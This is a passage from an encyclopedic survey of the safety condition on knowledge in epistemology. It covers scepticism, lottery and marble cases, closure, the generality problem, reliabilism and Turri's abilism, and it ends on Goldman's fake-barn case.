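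The last section ended with a complaint that safety doesn't explain why we seem not to know that we are not in vats. Sosa's explanation is that we confuse safety with sensitivity. We notice that we would believe we were not in a vat even if we were, and wrongly conclude that we could easily be mistaken.

Critics find this too easy, because the woman's belief is safe only if she is not in a vat and that possibility is remote, which is just what the sceptic doubts. Safety theorists can answer that they never meant to convince the sceptic. According to 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology*, a report in an online philosophy magazine, Hawthorne distinguishes calming someone who really fears she is in a vat from explaining how someone without that fear can know ordinary things. He thinks epistemology is much better at explaining than at calming. But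 he adds that an explanation needs a notion of closeness that doesn't already depend on who knows what. If we call the vat world remote because we think the woman knows she is not in it, its remoteness cannot explain why she knows.

A more formal worry is that closeness between worlds should be symmetrical, so if the vat world is not close to ours, ours is not close to it. 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions*, a shorter account of Hawthorne's views, concludes that a brain in a vat could safely believe that it had no body. Even if it believed this out of dogmatism, there would be no close world where it was wrong. Most philosophers who reject scepticism want to say that we can rule out being in a vat but that a brain in a vat cannot rule out being one of us, and symmetrical closeness makes this hard to say.

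Closure is also harder to keep than the example of the hands suggests. In *Safety, Closure, and Extended Methods*, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss Sheba, who sees a sheep in a field with no cows and infers that there is a sheep or a cow in the field. The sheep nearly escaped before she looked. If it had, someone would have kept her away from the field and told her that there was a sheep in it. She knows that there is a sheep, because her eyes would not have misled her. But she could easily have inferred "there is a sheep or a cow" from a false report. If her method for this conclusion is just inferring it from "there is a sheep", the conclusion is unsafe, and closure fails.

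Williamson's solution is to count her method for the premise as part of her method for the conclusion. An inference from what she sees is then a different method from an inference from what somebody tells her, and only the first matters. Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that this makes some knowledge absurdly easy to get. Suppose Sheba believes by sight that there is a sheep, and reads in tea leaves that she believes this by sight. She combines the two beliefs into "There is a sheep, and I believe so by sight", and then deduces from this that she believes so by sight. On Williamson's rule, her method for this last belief includes believing by sight that there is a sheep. She cannot use that method without the belief being true, so the belief is perfectly safe. If safe belief is knowledge, Sheba has learnt from tea leaves that she believes by sight that there is a sheep.

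One could answer that safety is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge, and that the tea leaves disqualify her for some other reason. But then Williamson's rule shows only that safety carries over from premises to conclusions, and whether knowledge does too also depends on whatever else it requires. Another answer is to apply the rule only when the person knows every premise. Goldstein and Hawthorne test this on Alice, who learns from a reliable source that three of her brothers went to the cinema and concludes from tea leaves that the fourth went too. She infers that all four went, and then that at least three did. She seems to know this last conclusion. But because she doesn't know one of the premises, the restricted rule no longer includes the reliable report in her method, and she could easily have relied on tea leaves for every brother and been wrong.

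### Safe beliefs and safe believers

Piller (2019) argues in *Beware of Safety* that the whole discussion is about the wrong thing, because people, not their beliefs, are safe or unsafe from error. Piller compares this to the way helmets protect builders and lifeboats protect sailors. Piller thinks epistemologists were right to value being safe from error but wrong to equate it with holding safe beliefs.

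Piller's argument starts from what we want when we want the truth. Someone who wants comfortable shoes wants shoes that fit his feet, not feet that fit a particular pair of shoes. Likewise, someone who wants the truth wants beliefs that fit the world, whatever it is like. A groom whose wedding is at nine wakes up and sees from his watch that it is ten to nine. He badly wants to know the time, and he shouts from the window to a passer-by to check. But he doesn't want it to be ten to nine, and he certainly doesn't want it to be ten to nine in all the nearby worlds where he believes it is. Piller concludes that the safety of this belief does not serve the groom's interest in the truth.

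The conclusion is premature. The groom doesn't want his belief to be knowledge either, because then it would be true and he would be late. Piller sees this and answers that the groom wants to know what time it is, whatever time it is. But a safety theorist can agree, and say that knowing what time it is consists partly in having a safe belief about it.

Another of Piller's examples is better. A man recognises an insult only when somebody shouts obscenities in his face. Whenever he believes that someone has insulted him, he is right, and he would be right in all the nearby worlds too, so these beliefs are safe. He is not safe from error, however, because he often misses subtler insults and believes that nobody has insulted him. The definitions of safety exclude these errors because they cover only worlds where he believes that he has been insulted. Still, when someone does shout obscenities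 at him, he surely knows that it is an insult, just as the birdwatcher knows that there is a heron. The example shows that a person with a poor ability can have safe beliefs, but it does not refute safety as a condition on knowledge.

Piller would replace safety with a broader kind of sensitivity, on which a person is safe from error about p if she would get it right in all the close worlds, whether p is true or false in them. This deals with the sceptic exactly as safety does. The woman is not in a vat in any close world, and in all of them she correctly believes that she is not. The reply to scepticism therefore depends on ignoring distant worlds, not on the direction of the safety conditional, and anyone who finds it too easy will find Piller's version too easy as well.

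### Lottery tickets and falling marbles

Max has one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets. Because of the odds, he believes it will lose, and it does. Like the ticket-holder in the last section, he doesn't seem to have known this, though he was more likely to be right than most of us are when we read a date in a newspaper. Safety offers an explanation. For Max to win, only a few balls would have had to come out of the drum differently. That is a small change, however improbable, so there is a close world where his ticket wins and he still believes it will lose.

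The explanation works only if closeness is different from probability, and it also threatens some ordinary knowledge. Suzy, who also has a ticket, believes that she won't be able to afford a house this year, and people would ordinarily say that she knows this. But if there is a close world where she wins, there is a close world where she can afford the house, so her belief about the house is no safer than her belief about the ticket. Closure creates the same problem, because if she knew that she couldn't afford the house, she could deduce that her ticket will lose.

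Quantum mechanics makes the problem general. When somebody drops a marble, there is a tiny chance that it will tunnel through the floor. If every event with some chance of happening happens in a close world, nobody knows that a dropped marble will land on the floor, and hardly anybody knows anything about the future. So a safety theorist must say that some events with a chance of happening don't happen in any close world. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio (2009), in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, show that this is not enough. They need only the much weaker assumption that anything with a *high* chance of happening happens in some close world. This is hard to deny, since a washing machine that will very probably break down could easily break down.

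Suppose that ten million people each drop a marble at the same moment, and that each marble has a one-in-a-million chance of tunnelling.

1. Each person knows that his or her own marble will land on the floor.
2. By safety, there is no close world where that person's marble tunnels, since he or she would still believe that it was going to land.
3. This holds for all ten million, so in every close world all the marbles land.
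4. But the chance that they all land is less than 1 in 20,000. It is very likely that at least one will tunnel, so there is a close world where one does.

The last two steps contradict each other. Nobody in the story has to believe anything about all the marbles together, so giving up closure doesn't remove the contradiction. It is also implausible that the first person knows where her marble will land if she is alone, but stops knowing when enough strangers start dropping marbles too.

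Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio see three ways out. One is to let a person know something even if she would be wrong in a few close worlds. This fits the lottery case badly, since it suggests that Max does know, though they wonder whether that is so bad. It also means that someone can again know that the defective match will light, even though a burst of radiation lights it, because in most close worlds it lights in the normal way. And it undermines reasoning from two premises, since two claims can each be true in most close worlds without both being true in most of them. Someone could know that it is raining, and that if it is raining she should take an umbrella, without knowing that she should take one.

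The next option is to measure closeness separately for each person, so that worlds where a stranger's marble tunnels can be close to the stranger and not to you. But one person can have beliefs about many marbles, or about whether each of many acquaintances will survive the night. If closeness gives extra weight to what matters to her, she may know that her friend Bill will survive but not that Fred will, because she doesn't care about Fred. Measuring closeness separately for each belief would avoid this. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio call that a serious option, although it means that somebody could know each of many things and be unable to know them all together.

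The remaining way out is to deny that a probable event must happen in some close world. Williamson takes it, and defends it by looking at how we talk about safety outside philosophy. If a gunman hit her, then she was not safe from gunmen. And if she was safe from X, Y, Z and everybody else, then she was safe from gunmen. Both inferences seem valid. They are valid if "safe" means that no gunman hit her in any close world, but not if it means that the risk was small, because unlikely things happen and many small risks add up to a large one. In *Probability and Danger* (2009), Williamson concludes that safety has the structure of necessity, not of probability, and that in extreme cases people know things that are objectively improbable. Someone who knows where each of ten million marbles will land, and competently combines this knowledge, knows that they will all land on the floor, even though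 the odds against it are more than 20,000 to 1.

Ordinary talk is less uniform than this. As Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio mention, people say that there is "no danger" of dying from a simple medical procedure because the chance is too small to worry about. They would say this about each of a million patients, but they wouldn't say that there is no danger of any of the million dying. Williamson has another example of improbable knowledge. If you give the name "Lucky" to whoever will win the lottery, you know before the draw that Lucky will win, although the person you have named has only a one-in-a-million chance. But your belief was certain to be true, because you would have named whoever won, whereas a belief that all the marbles will land was almost certain to be false. The "Lucky" example therefore doesn't make Williamson's conclusion about the marbles any easier to accept.

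Long chains of reasoning cause a further difficulty for safety. Suppose a logician carries out a million deductions, with a one-in-a-million chance at each step that her brain will misfire and lead her to a falsehood. There is about a 63 per cent chance that she will go wrong somewhere. She happens to make no mistakes, so if knowledge survives every competent deduction, she knows her final conclusion. John, an onlooker who cannot deduce anything himself, knows how risky the process is but adopts whatever she ends up believing. It seems that John doesn't know the conclusion, just as he wouldn't know the weather from an unreliable barometer. But her belief and his are true in exactly the same close worlds, so safety cannot explain the difference between them.

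### A lottery that could not easily have gone otherwise

Ochoa (2025), in *Safety, Lotteries, and Failures of the Imagination*, constructs a lottery where safety doesn't explain why a ticket holder fails to know that she lost, though it seemed to explain this in Max's case. Each planet in an intergalactic federation chooses one digit of the winning number by some vast, slow process. One planet, for example, lets fungus grow on platforms of 16,000 square kilometres until a patch in the shape of a digit appears. Annie correctly concludes from the odds that her ticket is not the winner. Every digit on it is wrong, so for her to win, an astronomical number of these processes would have had to turn out differently. The world where she wins is therefore extremely distant, and her belief is safe, but she seems to know no more than Max does.

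Ochoa adds a detail to the case that blocks any attempt to save the explanation by widening the range of worlds that count as close. Annie keeps her real ticket next to a box of forged copies that she plans to sell, and she knows where the real ticket is. Her boyfriend might have found the box and swapped the ticket for a copy, but he didn't. If Annie knows where her ticket is, the world with the swap must be too distant to matter, and the world where she wins is far more distant still.

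Another reply is that Annie could easily have held the winning ticket and believed by the same reasoning that it would lose. Ochoa changes the story again so that an algorithm derived the tickets from the genetic codes of the first citizens, and families have inherited them ever since. Annie could not easily have had another number in this version. The safety theorist can then point to Zhee-Vra, who does have the winning ticket and might have reasoned as Annie did. Ochoa responds by giving her a hereditary deficiency that makes her incapable of such reasoning. Presumably this exchange of replies and changes could continue.

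Annie's belief is safe but isn't knowledge, so her case doesn't refute the claim that knowledge requires safety. Ochoa argues against the claim that lottery beliefs fall short of knowledge because they are unsafe. Either being true by luck is not the same as being true but unsafe, or Max and Annie fail to know for some reason other than luck, for instance because odds alone don't justify an outright belief.

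But Annie's winning may not be as remote as Ochoa suggests. Dutant describes a proposal by Christopher Peacocke that something could easily have happened if a slight change in the initial conditions would have led to it. When fungus grows for thousands of years, a slight difference at the start could lead to a very different result. So Annie's winning may be quite close if closeness depends on how little would have had to change at the beginning, even though it is far away if closeness depends on overall similarity at the end.

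Dutant gives a similar example without the fungus. Sharon sees a rock that looks like a sheep and believes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden behind the rock. Roderick Chisholm invented this case, and safety easily explains why Sharon doesn't know: the sheep could easily have been elsewhere. Now suppose that this sheep always hides behind that rock because the rock is shaped like a sheep. Sharon could not easily have been wrong, but we judge that she knows no more than before. Dutant suggests that in making such judgements we treat a world as close if it is similar enough to ours and at least as normal. It would be normal for there to be no sheep behind the rock and, one might add, for a lottery to pick a different ticket. But he thinks it plausible that knowledge depends on what could have happened in the circumstances, not on what is normal, and that our judgement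 about the second case is mistaken.

### What makes a world close?

The arguments over marbles, fungus and sheep keep coming back to how one measures closeness. Hawthorne and Dietz (2023), in *The safety conception of knowledge*, set out five choices that face anyone who defends safety, and 3:16 AM's report of Hawthorne's views shows how much depends on this one. Philosophers who agree that knowledge requires safety have understood closeness in at least five ways:

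| Closeness as | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| objective chance | The past has a chance of 1, so any true belief about it is safe, while almost no belief about the future is |
| danger | A man blithely believes that the lion in front of him won't attack, and unknown to him someone has glued it to the ground |
| what could easily have happened | A man dogmatically believes that he will die soon, and he has a fatal illness without symptoms |
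| similarity between worlds | Tiny differences between particles can have strange results, so worlds very like ours include ones where the bag never reaches the basement |
| normality | It is hard to say what is normal |

Neither the man with the lion nor the man with the illness could easily have been wrong, but neither of them knows. A safety theorist can say that they fail some other condition, such as justification. Hawthorne has a general argument against adding conditions in this way. Suppose the man with the lion also looks at Russell's stopped clock at noon. His belief about the lion is safe but unjustified, and his belief about the time is justified but unsafe. He infers from them that either the lion won't attack or it is noon. This belief is safe because his belief about the lion is safe, and justified because his belief about the time is justified, but it isn't knowledge.

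Normality has an advantage over the others because it need not be symmetrical. A world where it is 70 degrees and feels like 70 is more normal than one where it is 80 and feels like 70. So someone in the normal world can rule out the strange one, even though someone in the strange world may be unable to rule out the normal one. Likewise, we could rule out being brains in vats, even though a brain in a vat may be unable to rule out being in our situation. *Safety's coordination problems* (2024) traces several difficulties for safety to the assumption that closeness is symmetrical, and leaves open whether an account based on normality would avoid them.

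Defining closeness by the person's situation as a knower also raises problems, as Baumann (2008) shows in *Is Knowledge Safe?*. If close worlds are those where the belief has the same truth value, every true belief is safe. If they are those where the person knows the same things, everything she knows is safe by definition. If they are those with the same initial conditions, the definition has to specify whether this means the conditions one second or ten minutes before she formed her belief. If they are those where she has the same evidence, it matters whether evidence includes facts she cannot detect. If it does, worlds where she is wrong tend to be excluded just because she is wrong there.

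Williamson accepts the circularity that Baumann finds unilluminating. Hawthorne suggests that this makes more sense if Williamson is building a model of knowledge than if he is analysing it. An economist's model can show how prices respond to a shortage while leaving out most of what people do. Similarly, a model of perception that includes only how warm it feels and how warm it is can show how a rough impression gives rough knowledge. A single counterexample would refute an analysis, but it may show only where a model stops being useful. However, such a model cannot settle a disputed case, because people who disagree about whether the driver among the fake barns knows that he is looking at a barn will also disagree about which worlds are close.

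## What counts as the same way of forming a belief

Every definition of safety tests a belief only in worlds where the person forms it by the same method, and so does Nozick's final version of sensitivity. Whether a belief is safe or sensitive can therefore depend as much on what counts as the same method as on which worlds are close.

A good method is a reliable one, but it is easy to run together three different properties:

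- A method's actual record is the share of true beliefs among all those it ever produces.
- Its record across possible situations also includes the beliefs it would produce on other occasions.
- Safety belongs to a single belief, which must be true in the close worlds where the person forms it by that method.

Suppose a man predicts rain from his cat's behaviour twice in his life and is right both times. His method has a perfect actual record, but it would often have failed if he had kept using it. Max believes, because of the odds, that his lottery ticket will lose. His method has an excellent record, both actual and counterfactual, since it misleads only one ticket-holder in a million. But his belief is unsafe if a world where he wins is close. A belief can also be safe without being reliably formed. Hirvelä (2019), in *Global Safety*, imagines someone who believes by wishful thinking that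 he is not a brain in a vat. If vat worlds are remote, his belief is safe, though wishful thinking has a very poor record.

"Reliable" usually describes both actual and counterfactual performance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, Goldman called a process reliable if it produces true beliefs in actual situations and would also do so in relevant counterfactual ones. Reliabilism about knowledge is the view that knowledge requires a reliable method, and one can accept it without thinking that justification requires one too.

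A method may also be reliable about some claims and not others. It is locally reliable about p if most of the beliefs in p that it produces are true, and globally reliable if most of its beliefs are true across a range of claims. A birdwatcher who never mistakes another bird for a robin, but constantly mixes up all the others, is locally reliable when she believes she sees a robin, though her identifications as a whole are unreliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Nozick and Dretske required only local reliability for knowledge, Colin McGinn only global reliability, and Goldman, by 1986, both. Sosa's safety condition is a strict kind of local reliability, because it requires p to be true in every close world where the person believes it.

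### A sum chosen by a coin

A boy can't remember whether 7 × 8 is 54 or 56. He decides to believe 56 if a coin lands heads and 54 if it lands tails. It lands heads, so he believes that 7 × 8 = 56, but he doesn't know it.

But 7 × 8 = 56 is a necessary truth, so there is no possible world where the boy believes it and is wrong. His belief is therefore perfectly safe, and the coin is perfectly reliable about this one claim. Sensitivity doesn't help, as Hannah's belief about the number 4657 showed, and Nozick accepted that his condition could not apply to such truths. The boy lacks knowledge because he could just as easily have believed that 7 × 8 = 54. To explain this, a safety theorist has to consider beliefs other than the one he holds.

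Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with a broken calculator. In Hirvelä's version, Paige enters 12 × 13 and correctly believes the answer on the screen, 156, without knowing that the machine displays answers at random. Pritchard at first avoided such cases by limiting his account to contingent truths, those that could have been false. Hirvelä replies with an example of John Greco's, in which Fred, who is colour-blind, looks at a frog and correctly believes that it is green. Because of how they evolved, all the frogs in the area are green, and no others could easily have got there. That the frog is green is a contingent truth, but Fred's belief, like Paige's, is safe because what he believes could not easily have been false, however carelessly he came to believe it.

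Safety was supposed to capture the kind of luck that rules out knowledge, and Paige is plainly lucky. So even if safety is only one requirement among several, it isn't enough to say that Paige and Fred fail another. Hirvelä traces the trouble to Pritchard's account of luck. Suppose a football team wins 2–0, and in most nearby worlds the score is different. On his account, the fans are lucky that it was 2–0. But if their team wins by even more in most of those worlds, they weren't lucky. Whether an outcome is lucky depends on what might have happened instead, so whether a true belief is lucky depends on what else the person might have believed.

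Vague words provide a separate reason to look at other beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Jackson believes that Pollock, who has nineteen hairs, is bald. If people had used "bald" a little more strictly, Jackson would have thought the same words but believed something different and false.

Pritchard and Williamson have both proposed global versions of safety. Pritchard's later condition covers any belief the person might form on the same basis. Williamson's says that if someone knows p on a certain basis, then in close cases any belief in a proposition close to p, on a basis close to that one, is true. Hirvelä asks what makes propositions close. If two propositions are close when the same sentence can express both, "12 × 13 = 146" is not close to "12 × 13 = 156". If they are close when one is true in a world near one where the other is true, no false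 equation is close to a true one, because false equations are true in no world. Williamson is not trying to analyse knowledge, so he could leave closeness undefined, but the condition would then be vague on the point that matters in Paige's case.

### One look, three descriptions

Pritchard's version needs an account of what counts as the same basis, though it doesn't need close propositions. In a case of Goldman's, Oscar sees a dachshund on a heath and believes that there is a dog in front of him. He tends to mistake wolves for dogs, and if the dachshund had not been there, a wolf would have been. Suppose also that wolves greatly outnumber dogs on this heath. Most people would say that Oscar knows he is looking at a dog. He formed this belief from a single look, but there are many ways to describe how he formed it.

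| Oscar's method | Are most of its beliefs true? | Could he easily have used it and been wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| using his eyes | yes, since he is right about trees, paths and clouds | yes, about the wolf |
| judging by eye whether an animal on the heath is a dog | no, since most of the animals he calls dogs are wolves | yes, about the wolf |
| judging by eye that a dachshund, close by in good light, is a dog | yes | no |

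Oscar and the heath stay the same from row to row, but his method goes from reliable to unreliable and back, and his belief goes from unsafe to safe. Choosing the narrowest description doesn't solve this. Whatever Oscar did at that exact moment produced only one belief, which was true, so his method counts as perfectly reliable. The same holds for every true belief, including the boy's, if his method was tossing a coin that landed heads. Very broad descriptions make knowledge too hard to get. Anyone who uses her eyes could easily be wrong about something, so on Pritchard's global condition hardly anybody would know anything by sight.

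The generality problem is the problem of saying which description matters, and why. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed it against reliabilism, asking for a rule that picks out a single type of process in every case. Without such a rule, both sides of a dispute can choose the description that suits them. Zhao's *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* illustrates this with a case from Sven Bernecker. Mia asks a customer in a football bar how a match ended, and he tells her, correctly, that it was a tie. The customers there always know who won but are often wrong about the score, and he could easily have given her a score instead. Mia could easily have formed a false belief if her method is believing a customer who seems to know about football, but not if it is believing a customer who says that the match was a tie.

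Williamson admits that safety faces the generality problem. He holds that whether two bases are alike, like how close two cases are, depends partly on whether the person knows. The description of Oscar's method therefore cannot explain why Oscar knows.

### Seeing, hallucinating and walking away from a pencil

Descriptions of methods also differ in whether they can mention things the person is unable to detect. On an internal description, two people whose brains are in exactly the same state always use the same method, but on an external description they may not. Suppose one woman sees a cup and another has a hallucination that puts her brain in the same state. On the internal description, both go by how things look, while on the external one, the first sees and the second hallucinates. Now suppose somebody nearly slipped the first woman a drug that would have made her hallucinate a cup.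 This threatens her knowledge on the internal description but not on the external one, where hallucinating would count as a different method.

Nozick held that two methods differ only if the person using them can always tell them apart, which makes seeing and a perfect hallucination the same method. Williamson and Pritchard reject this requirement. Pritchard notes that people can be wrong about which method they are using. A man may think he recognised a colleague's face when he read her name badge, and whether his belief is safe depends on the method he actually used. The requirement also seems to start a regress, since he would have to know by what method he knew his method, and so on.

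The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a pencil to explain why Williamson describes methods narrowly and externally.

1. A woman stands at a desk in good light, sees a pencil on it, and knows that it is there.
2. She walks slowly backwards with her eyes on the pencil until it is only a blur. By then she is guessing, and could easily take a pen for a pencil.
3. If looking at the desk is one method throughout, she could easily have used that method from the far end of the room and been wrong. So she didn't know about the pencil even when she stood next to it.
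4. But she did know. So her method must have changed on the way, although no single step made a difference that she could notice.

Williamson's allowance for close bases then roughly determines where her knowledge ends. Suppose that she first runs a risk of error thirty steps from the desk. Her basis at twenty-nine steps is almost the same, so she doesn't know there either, even if she would be right. At three steps she knows, because the view from three steps is not close to the view from thirty. Her ignorance at the far end doesn't spread back to the desk, because each view can be close to the next without the first being close to the last.

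The example supports Williamson's general claim that hardly any condition is luminous. A condition is luminous if a person in it is always in a position to know that she is. In *Luminous Margins* (2004), Weatherson argues that Williamson uses the wrong form of the safety rule, and that the correct form might not conflict with luminosity.

The pencil example counts against broad descriptions and against Nozick's requirement, but it doesn't show that methods need external descriptions. A pencil looks sharp from close by and blurred from across the room, so someone who describes methods internally but narrowly can also say that the woman's method changed. Williamson's wedding ring example is a clearer test. He thinks that seeing a ring on someone who wears it reliably is a different basis for believing she is married than seeing one on someone who doesn't, though the two rings could look exactly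 alike.

However, external descriptions can make safety too easy to satisfy. Pritchard discusses a very reliable clock that might have failed, and treats its working properly as part of the person's basis. Hirvelä answers with a version of another of Goldman's cases. Tom has good reason to trust a box of thermometers, picks one at random, and correctly believes that his temperature is 38.2 degrees. He happened to pick the only one that worked, and could very easily have picked another. But if the thermometer's working properly is part of Tom's basis, he could not easily have been misled on that basis, so his belief is safe.

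### Which other beliefs matter

Hirvelä's own solution starts from the idea that only beliefs formed through an intellectual ability, or "virtue", can be knowledge. The theory then needs to sort only the methods that involve such abilities. Adapting conditions from Fernando Broncano-Berrocal, Hirvelä proposes that two beliefs come from the same virtuous method only if

1. the methods behind them are equally reliable about the same range of claims and in the same range of circumstances,
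2. both beliefs rest on the same faculty, such as sight or memory, and
3. the person forms each belief in circumstances where the method behind the other is reliable.

Oscar therefore knows. A wolf looks nothing like a dachshund, and Oscar doesn't reliably pick out dogs when looking at wolves, so he would have used a different method on the wolf. Paige and Tom don't know, because they would have used the same method with the same care and got a wrong answer. The boy with the coin isn't a candidate for knowledge, because tossing a coin isn't an ability.

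This still counts too many beliefs as relevant. Sofia points at an apple in a bowl and correctly believes that it is an apple, but all the other fruit is convincing plastic. Hirvelä thinks Sofia doesn't know that it is an apple, though she surely knows that there is a bowl on the table. She uses her eyes in the same way for both beliefs, so a further restriction is needed. We should ask only whether she could easily have reached a false answer to the question she was trying to answer. "That's an orange" is a false answer to "What is in the bowl?" but doesn't answer "Is there a bowl on the table?" Paige's question is what 12 × 13 is, and she could easily have got that wrong.

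It is not always clear what question a person is asking. Someone who overhears in a corridor that it is raining may not have been asking anything. Hirvelä offers only rough guidelines, such as looking at the practical interests of the person and of those discussing her. Hirvelä also concedes that there is some pressure to say that Sofia knows if she cares only whether there are any apples in the bowl. She could then lose her knowledge about the apple just by becoming curious about the rest of the fruit. Condition 3 also brings back the generality problem on a smaller scale, since applying it requires deciding how finely to divide up circumstances.

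Zhao argues that no existing way of choosing the relevant beliefs will work, and compares two cases. In the first, from José Zalabardo, Roger has a friend, Novak, who says he works for MI6, the British intelligence service. Roger believes that MI6 keeps no brains in vats because Novak tells him so. Novak is reliable on everything else, but he wrongly thinks that MI6 does keep them, and he lies to hide it. Roger's belief is true only because the lie and the mistake cancel out. The second case adapts one of Jennifer Lackey's. Stella, a schoolteacher, is a creationist, but she teaches evolution from reliable sources because the evidence supports it. Her school also requires her to say that she believes what she teaches. Her pupils learn from her that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and most philosophers who discuss the case think the pupils know this.

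Neither Roger nor the pupils could easily have been wrong about the claim itself, but they could easily have formed the false belief that the speaker believes what he or she says. If that false belief counts against safety, Roger's belief about MI6 is unsafe, as it should be, but so is the pupils' belief about evolution. If it doesn't count, the pupils' belief is safe, but so is Roger's. On Hirvelä's condition it doesn't count, because "Novak thinks that MI6 keeps no brains" is not an answer to Roger's question.

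The cases seem to differ in where the testimony comes from. Stella's lessons depend on evidence about evolution, whereas what Novak says depends on a mistake and a lie. The beliefs therefore differ in how they connect to the facts, not in what could easily have happened. Gaultier (2025) similarly concludes in *Knowledge, Modal Robustness, and Mathematical Platonism* that a belief in a necessary truth can be both safe and sensitive and still be true by luck, so ruling out luck requires a different kind of condition. As with Annie's lottery ticket, knowledge may still require safety, but safety doesn't fully explain what is wrong with luck.

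### Can an unreliable ability give knowledge?

Everyone in these disputes assumes that a method must be right most of the time to produce knowledge, at least under the correct description, but John Turri denies this. On his view, which he calls abilism, knowledge is roughly true belief that manifests a person's cognitive ability, and an ability can fail more often than it succeeds.

Turri argues in *Unreliable Knowledge* that unreliable abilities can produce achievements. Alexander Ovechkin scored on about one in eight of his shots in the National Hockey League between 2005 and 2010, and many of those goals were achievements. A baby's first two steps are an achievement too, though he usually falls over at that age. Since knowledge is an intellectual achievement, we should expect that an unreliable ability can produce it too, unless somebody can show that knowledge is special. Such knowledge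 wouldn't be just luck, because having an unreliable ability is different from having none.

Turri, in *A New Paradigm for Epistemology*, also reports nine experiments, with 1,262 participants in all, on whether people ordinarily think that knowledge requires reliability. In four of them participants read about a man called Alvin and chose whether he "knows" something or "only thinks" it. In two of these stories, Alvin reads an accurate test result that tells him what percentage of his visual beliefs, or of the beliefs he forms by reading, are true. In the other two, he remembers an errand or a friend's driving directions. When Alvin's belief was true, the percentages who chose "knows" (or "knew") were:

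| What Alvin relies on | Unreliable | Reliable |
|---|---|---|
| eyesight (10 or 90 per cent of beliefs true) | 75 | 87 |
| reading (10 or 90 per cent of beliefs true) | 74 | 74 |
| memory for an errand | 86 | 88 |
| memory for driving directions | 77 | 80 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In another story, Carolyn can read words that flash on a screen for 120 milliseconds, which almost nobody can do. The word "corn" appears and she reports it correctly. Even when she was right only 30 per cent of the time, about 80 per cent of participants said she knew the word if she had used her ability, compared with about 25 per cent if she had guessed. In a later experiment, participants credited her with knowledge while agreeing that she might have made a mistake had a different word appeared. Turri concludes that people do not think knowledge requires safety from error.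 But the question was about other words, so the answers concern global safety and do not show whether Carolyn could easily have reported "corn" when the word was something else.

Reliabilists can use the generality problem, usually an objection to their view, to reply here. It is natural to imagine that Carolyn sometimes makes out the word and sometimes doesn't. Making out the word is then a much narrower method than taking the test, and it is nearly always right. Alvin's poor reading score could likewise come mostly from texts that are harder to read than a number on a page. In the memory stories, "very unreliable" suggests a man who forgets things. Forgetting leaves him with no belief rather than a false one, so the few memories he has could still be mostly true. Participants tended to rate Alvin's faculties as unreliable even when they said he knew, but they were rating each faculty as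 a whole. Turri also notes that all the stories involve simple beliefs from perception and memory, and that people may judge inference differently.

Dixon (2020), in *Reliable Knowledge*, attacks the argument from achievements. Some achievements do require reliability. Winning an archery tournament, for example, usually requires hitting the mark again and again. Examples of achievements that don't require reliability therefore support the argument only if there is a reason to think that knowledge is one of them. Dixon also rejects Turri's other main example, the television doctor Gregory House, who infers whatever illness best explains the symptoms and usually gets it wrong two or three times before he gets it right. Turri thinks that House knows the diagnosis when he finally gets it right. Dixon replies that House is unusually good at thinking of diagnoses worth testing, but knows which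 is correct only when a test confirms it or the treatment works. Dixon's description seems more natural, given how often House is wrong first.

Dixon's best case is Ashley, a singer who can name a single piano note by ear almost half the time and is never more than a semitone out. She hears a D flat and says "D flat" before anyone has told her she is right. Her belief is true because of a real ability, yet she doesn't seem to know it. This need not conflict with what participants said about Carolyn, who did worse. Ashley presumably hears the note in much the same way whether or not she names it correctly, so she has no narrower method, like making out the word, that would be reliable when she gets it right.

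Some reliabilists instead use closure to argue that knowledge requires a reliable method. If a person could know something by a method that is usually wrong, she could deduce that it had not misled her this time, and so know that too, relying only on the method itself. That is absurd, but Baumann's thermometer example showed that the same reasoning is nearly as absurd when the method is good. The argument therefore counts against closure at least as much as against unreliable knowledge.

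Abilism also needs to describe methods. Turri suggests that an ability may only need to do better than chance, but an ability's success rate depends on how the ability is described. Carolyn's rate is 30 per cent if her ability is described as reading words that flash past, and close to 100 per cent if it is described as reading those she manages to make out.

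## Fake barns: good eyes in misleading surroundings

Henry is driving through the countryside with his son, naming the things they see. He has excellent eyesight, and the light traffic lets him look carefully at each one. He points out a barn. It really is a barn, and most people would say he knows it is. But Henry has just entered a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. He hasn't reached any of them yet, but if one had stood where the barn stands, he would have taken it for a barn. On learning this, many people take back their claim that he knows.

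Goldman introduced the case in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976) without crediting anyone else with inventing it. According to a footnote in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments* (Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2014), he attributed the idea to Carl Ginet in 2009. Fake barns elsewhere in the district don't change the cause of Henry's belief or his evidence for it, so neither Goldman's own causal theory nor the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief can explain why they should matter.

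### Telling a barn from its look-alikes

Goldman's new proposal was that a person knows p only if he can tell the actual situation apart from every relevant possible situation in which p is false. He connected this with an old use of "know", as when Hamlet claims to know a hawk from a handsaw. Suppose Sam sees Judy in the street and correctly believes that she is Judy. Judy has an identical twin, Trudy, who might well have been there instead. If Sam would have mistaken Trudy for Judy, he doesn't know that he is looking at Judy.

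This needs a restriction, because Oscar, who mistakes wolves for dogs, can still know that a dachshund is a dog. Goldman counts only what he calls perceptual equivalents, situations that would give the person an experience just like the actual one in every respect that helps cause the belief. If Sam ignores eyebrows when he recognises Judy, Trudy's presence is a perceptual equivalent of Judy's even if their eyebrows differ in shape. A wolf is not equivalent to a dachshund, because Oscar's belief that the dachshund is a dog depends on its long body and droopy ears.

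Goldman describes each situation by the object, its properties, and how it is placed in relation to the viewer, which covers distance, angle and lighting. Any of these may vary. If a barn front stood in place of the barn, with the road and the light unchanged, Henry would have the same experience, form the same belief and be wrong. So if this possibility is relevant, he doesn't know that he is looking at a barn.

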